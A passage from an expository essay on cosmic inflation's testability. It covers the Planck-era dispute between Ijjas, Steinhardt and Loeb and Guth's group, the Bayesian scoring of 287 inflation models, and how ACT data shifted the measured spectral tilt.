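| φ⁴ | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| φ² | 0.960 | 0.967 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| φ | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Cube root of φ | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Starobinsky's plateau | 0.960 | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 1 − e^(−qφ), with q² = 8 | 0.960 | 0.967 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

The last two potentials flatten into a plateau at high φ. Alexei Starobinsky obtained one of them in 1980 by adding a term to Einstein's theory of gravity. For the other, 1 − e^(−qφ), the tilt is about 1 − 2/N and r is about 8/(q²N²) unless q is very small. Raising q can make r arbitrarily small, so failing to detect gravitational waves could never refute this family. But the tilt does not depend on q. If N lies between 50 and 60, a measured tilt of 0.98 would count against every value of q.

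### The case against inflation

In March 2013 the European Planck satellite team published the most detailed map of the CMB up to then. The team measured a tilt of 0.9603 ± 0.0073 and found r to be below 0.12. These values counted against φ⁴, were hard to reconcile with φ², and fit the plateau models. The team presented the result as support for the simplest inflationary models.

Ijjas, Steinhardt and Loeb disagreed in *Inflationary paradigm in trouble after Planck2013* (2013). Paul Steinhardt had helped develop inflation in the early 1980s and later became one of its main critics. The three physicists accepted that the data are what one expects from a plateau potential, but argued that a plateau potential is not what one expects from inflation.

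Their main example is a potential with a flat hilltop in the middle, a valley on each side, and steep walls beyond. The field can reach a valley from the hilltop or from the wall. Inflation can start from a much wider range of field strengths on the wall than on the hilltop, and the maximum N is about 30 million times larger. They argued that if inflation happened, the field probably came down the wall. Planck's data favoured the hilltop, and they called this conflict the unlikeliness problem.

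Starting conditions were a second difficulty. The energy density of a plateau is at most a trillionth of the universe's when it emerged from the big bang, so inflation could not begin at once, and unevenness would grow in the meantime and could prevent it from starting. They calculated that inflation would need a region already smooth over a billion times the volume that the simplest models need, although inflation was supposed to explain the smoothness.

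The third difficulty was the multiverse. In most models, quantum jumps keep pushing the field back up the curve in some places, so inflation always continues somewhere. It produces infinitely many separate regions with different properties, and in Guth's phrase, anything that can happen will happen an infinite number of times. To say what a typical region looks like, physicists need a rule, called a measure, for comparing infinite numbers of regions, and they have not agreed on one.

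Ijjas, Steinhardt and Loeb (2014), in *Inflationary schism after Planck2013*, concluded that every prediction of inflation needs a potential, starting conditions and a measure, and that supporters were now choosing all three to match observations. They cited a proof that a potential with one field and three parameters can match any values of the standard measured quantities, chiefly the overall strength of the ripples, the tilt and r. They wrote that future data had "no significance" for this version of the theory. Ijjas, Steinhardt and Loeb (2017), in *Pop goes the universe*, wrote in Scientific American that inflation is "so flexible that no experiment can ever disprove it".

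The critics thought the textbook version of inflation, with a simple potential and typical starting conditions, made definite predictions that were failing. In 2013 they said that an r of 0.13 to 0.16, as φ² predicts, would ease the problem, and that an r of 0.01 or less would rule out such simple potentials. The upper limit on r is now 0.038, which already excludes φ² and φ. The critics call inflation untestable only when its supporters drop the simple potentials and keep the theory.

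Ijjas, Steinhardt and Loeb preferred a universe that contracted slowly and then bounced, which they said could also produce the observed pattern without a multiverse. Nautilus' *The Inflated Debate Over Cosmic Inflation* pointed out that Steinhardt had been promoting this alternative for decades. Linde (2014) wrote in *Inflationary Cosmology after Planck 2013* that Steinhardt made a bet in a talk two weeks before Planck's release, lost it, and then published a paper saying that the data supported the rival theory. Linde is one of inflation's founders, so neither side was neutral. Whether the rival theory is better does not affect the argument about potentials.

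### The case for inflation

Guth, Kaiser and Nomura (2013), in *Inflationary Paradigm after Planck 2013*, replied that simple models make several of the same predictions whatever their potential. Space should be very nearly flat, the tilt should be close to 1 but usually slightly below it, and the ripples should follow a bell curve. Ripples of similar width should oscillate in step, which produces a series of sharp peaks in the CMB. Observations had confirmed all of these predictions. Guth and colleagues saw nothing wrong with learning the potential from data, since physicists had learned many features of the Standard Model of particle physics the same way.

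Guth and colleagues also disputed the calculations behind the three difficulties. If the early universe was curved like a saddle, a smooth region could have grown along with the expansion, and it would have needed a width of only 1 to 15 times the basic length scale of the time, compared with 1,000 times in the critics' estimate. The unlikeliness argument assumed that more expansion makes a history more probable. Guth and colleagues traced this assumption to a measure that counts regions by volume up to a fixed time. That measure favours very young regions so strongly that it gives a universe as old as ours a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power 10⁵⁵. Measures that avoid this absurd result do not make histories with more inflation more probable.

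This is a good answer to the claim that inflation makes plateaus improbable, but it also makes inflation harder to test. Guth and colleagues admitted that nobody can yet calculate whether to expect a plateau or a steep wall. They would treat the failure of such a prediction as information about the measure, not as evidence against inflation. If the theory does not predict the potential, data about the potential cannot contradict it, so the testable content has to come from the predictions that the models share.

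Guth, Kaiser, Linde and Nomura replied to the 2017 article in a letter that 29 other physicists signed, including Stephen Hawking, Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten. *A Cosmic Controversy*, printed in Scientific American, says that a theory can be testable even if its predictions depend on the choice of parameters. For example, the Standard Model has at least 19 parameters that physicists had to measure. Inflation's standard models "could have failed" the tests on flatness and on the ripples, and the data had ruled some of them out. When Guth proposed inflation, the average density of the universe was uncertain by at least a factor of three. Measurements have since matched the density that flat space requires to within about half a per cent.

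Ijjas and colleagues answered that the Standard Model makes definite predictions once physicists measure its parameters, but an inflationary model still produces an infinite variety of regions. Sean Carroll, one of the signatories, wrote in *Is Inflationary Cosmology Science?* that we judge theories by the predictions we can test. On that view, the other regions do not matter as long as the model describes ours.

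The comparison with particle physics is also weak because inflation has far less data to test it. The Standard Model's parameters have to agree with thousands of separate measurements, so a few can set the parameters and the rest can test the model. Inflation's potential has to agree only with the strength of the ripples, the tilt, a limit on r and a few other limits. Fitting a potential with three parameters takes most of that evidence and leaves little to test it. The shared predictions are better evidence because they don't require this fitting, although they are rather loose. As the letter acknowledged, nobody had yet needed to go beyond the standard class of models, which had not been guaranteed.

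In *Inflation after Planck*, Chowdhury, Martin and colleagues (2019) reviewed the criticisms and concluded that Planck's data had strengthened the case for inflation, though important questions remained open.

### Scoring 287 models

Jérôme Martin, Christophe Ringeval and Vincent Vennin have catalogued the proposed potentials since 2013 in the *Encyclopædia Inflationaris*, which covers slow-roll models, where a single field moves slowly down its curve. *Cosmic Inflation at the Crossroads* (Martin, Ringeval and Vennin, 2024) scored 287 of these models by marginal likelihood, the measure that Jefferys and Berger had applied to Mercury. For each model, the calculation averages over a prior for the parameters of the potential and another for reheating.

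They classed more than 40 per cent of the models as strongly disfavoured, meaning that the best model beat each of them by more than about 150 to 1. About 20 per cent came within 2.7 to 1 of the best model, too close to tell apart from it. The best model was a version of the curve 1 − e^(−qφ).

They also scored a general version of slow roll that specifies no potential, only broad ranges for how fast the expansion rate changes. The best-scoring model was favored over this version by only about 2.8 to 1. The data therefore count decisively against many potentials but give little reason to single out one. The general version is also very permissive. With negligible gravitational waves, its prior allowed any tilt from about 0.8 to 1.2, whereas cosmologists have measured the tilt to within about 0.004.

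These percentages depend on how one counts models, because Martin and colleagues treat the same potential with two different priors as two models. One potential, from a theory called Dual Inflation, has a single parameter f and appears four times, with f allowed anywhere from 0.00001 to 1, only in the lower part of that range, only in the upper part, or fixed at 1. Every entry starts with the same probability, 1/287, so a potential with four entries starts with four times the weight of a potential with one. The catalogue shows that particular models can fail, but the 40 per cent is a share of the models that theorists have proposed and Martin and colleagues have listed, so it does not measure how much inflation as a whole rules out.

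The scoring does discourage endless adjustment. Martin and colleagues had added 113 models since their earlier comparison, many of which theorists proposed after seeing Planck's first results. Yet many did no better than much older, simple models, because extra parameters spread their predictions too widely and some proposals ignored reheating. For a given potential, reheating determines N and so shifts the predicted tilt. The data now constrain reheating too, providing an average of 1.3 bits of information about it, which is equivalent to cutting the plausible range to about 40 per cent of its original width.

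Martin and colleagues discuss the objection that theorists can always modify inflation. If the ripples showed extra oscillations, slow roll would fail, but a potential with a bump in the right place could explain them. If the ripples also departed from a bell curve, someone could add more fields. They agree that this process has no end, but reply that the same is true of quantum field theory, the framework behind the Standard Model. Nobody tries to refute quantum field theory itself, only the particular theories built within it. They fairly describe how physicists treat frameworks, but they concede part of the critics' point, since refuting a model does not put its framework at risk.

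### A shift in the measured tilt

Martin and colleagues had left out data from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope (ACT) in Chile, partly because of a possible small disagreement with Planck. In March 2025 the ACT team released new measurements based on five years of observations, with about a third of Planck's noise in polarization. Calabrese, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope*, combined them with Planck's data and with galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). The preferred tilt rose:

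| Data | Tilt |
|---|---|
| Planck alone | 0.9649 ± 0.0044 |
| ACT and the older WMAP satellite | 0.9660 ± 0.0046 |
| Planck and ACT | 0.9709 ± 0.0038 |
| Planck, ACT, gravitational lensing and DESI's first release | 0.9743 ± 0.0034 |
| Planck, ACT and the South Pole Telescope | 0.9682 ± 0.0032 |
| The same three and DESI's second release | 0.9728 ± 0.0029 |

The figures come from *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025) and *Inflation in a nutshell* (2026). The difference between 0.9649 and 0.9743 is about two standard deviations. The higher value is harder to reconcile with the models that had done best, since Starobinsky's plateau gives 0.967 when N is 60 and 0.960 when N is 50.

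Combining ACT's data with Planck's accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in the tilt from 0.9649 to 0.9743, and gravitational lensing and the galaxy maps account for the rest. With the South Pole Telescope's data included, adding the galaxy maps raises the tilt from 0.9682 to 0.9728. The maps measure distances, not the tilt, using a typical separation between galaxies as a ruler. But in the fit to the CMB, the tilt and the density of matter can partly compensate for each other. DESI's maps imply a somewhat lower density of matter than the CMB does, so the combined fit gives a higher tilt. *Inflation in a nutshell* reports that this increase may reflect the disagreement between the two kinds of data within the standard model of cosmology. As in Duhem's account of Foucault's experiment, the measurement tests the potential only together with other assumptions, and one of those may be wrong.

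Renata Kallosh, Linde and Diederik Roest responded before the end of the month with a model that has a higher tilt. By July, *ACT Implications for Hilltop Inflation* (2025) cited at least nine papers that reconsidered models in light of ACT's data. *(Lovelock)² inflation* (2025) proposed a modified theory of gravity to explain the new tilt, and *Shifted Hybrid Realization of Non-Minimal Higgs Inflation in Light of ACT DR6* (2026) modified a model in which the inflaton is the known Higgs field. *Two-parameter continuous deformation of Starobinsky inflation* (2026) added two parameters to Starobinsky's model to connect Planck's tilt with the higher one while keeping N between 50 and 60. In October 2026, *Cosmological constraints on single-field inflation models from ACT/SPT data* (2026) presented potentials with a bump or dip, a step, or two nearly flat stretches. All three produce unusually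 strong ripples at small scales and still agree with the higher tilt.

Other theorists kept the potential and adjusted reheating. Zharov (2025), in *Reheating ACTs on Starobinsky and Higgs inflation*, found that the new figure excluded both models at two standard deviations, but that they agreed well with the data for many possible kinds of reheating. The tilt of Starobinsky's model is roughly 1 − 2/N, so matching 0.9743 exactly requires an N of about 78, while coming within two standard deviations requires only about 62. N can exceed 60 if the energy left after inflation thinned out faster than radiation does. Zharov concluded that it was "premature to reject these models".

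In 2013, Ijjas and colleagues objected that Starobinsky's plateau exists only if the equations of gravity stop at the square of the curvature. They saw no reason for the equations to stop there, and any further term would ruin the plateau. *The implications of inflation for the last ACT* (2025) suggests that further terms, which theorists expect from quantum gravity, might fix the model's disagreement with the data. As long as nobody can calculate the size of these terms independently, whether they are a problem for the model or a fix depends on the tilt that astronomers measure.

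This episode supports the critics on one point, because theorists produced models to match the new preferred tilt within weeks, just as they had for the lower one. But the same paper finds that older models with potentials proportional to a small power of φ still fit. The new limit on r also rules out several previously favoured models for any N from 50 to 60.

Comparing marginal likelihoods tests whether a better fit justifies an extra parameter. With N at 60, Starobinsky's model predicts a tilt 2.2 standard deviations below the ACT and DESI value. A model that matches that value perfectly makes the data about 12 times as probable. But if fewer than one in 12 of the new parameter's plausible values raise the tilt enough, averaging over them cancels the gain. A shift of two standard deviations is therefore weak evidence both against Starobinsky's model and for any particular replacement.

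The shared predictions passed another test. Calabrese and colleagues confirmed that the ripples are nearly equally strong at all widths, and found that matter and radiation vary together, as single-field models predict. A tilt that changed quickly with width would be evidence against slow roll. They measured its rate of change as 0.0062 ± 0.0052, which is 1.3 standard deviations from the φ² prediction of about −0.0006.

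### What supporters would accept as a refutation

Supporters readily name observations that would rule out particular models or the whole slow-roll class, but they rarely name one that would rule out inflation itself. In Undark's *A Debate Over Cosmic Inflation (and Editing at Scientific American) Gets Heated* (2017), David Kaiser said he was not claiming that inflation is right, only that it raises testable questions. In the same article, Guth called it "totally outrageous" to suggest that some scientists still accept inflation while believing it untestable.

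Every single-field slow-roll model, whatever its potential, predicts that gravitational waves from inflation have their own tilt, equal to −r/8. A measurement that broke this relation would refute all of these models. But astronomers would first have to detect the waves. With r below 0.038, the predicted tilt is also smaller than 0.005 in magnitude, which no planned experiment is likely to distinguish from zero.

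Guth has been more specific about what would rule out eternal inflation, the version that produces a multiverse. It implies that conserved quantities, such as charge and angular momentum, should average to zero across the universe. In a remark quoted in Peter Woit's blog post *Multiverse Politics*, Guth said that eternal inflation "would no longer be an option" if physicists became sure that either of these did not. He and Yasunori Nomura also calculated in 2012 that the multiverse, as physicists currently understand it, would be excluded if space curved like the surface of a sphere by more than about one part in 10,000. A version of inflation that ends everywhere could survive either finding. The 33 physicists cited a measurement of the density to within half a per cent, which is about 50 times too coarse to detect that much curvature.
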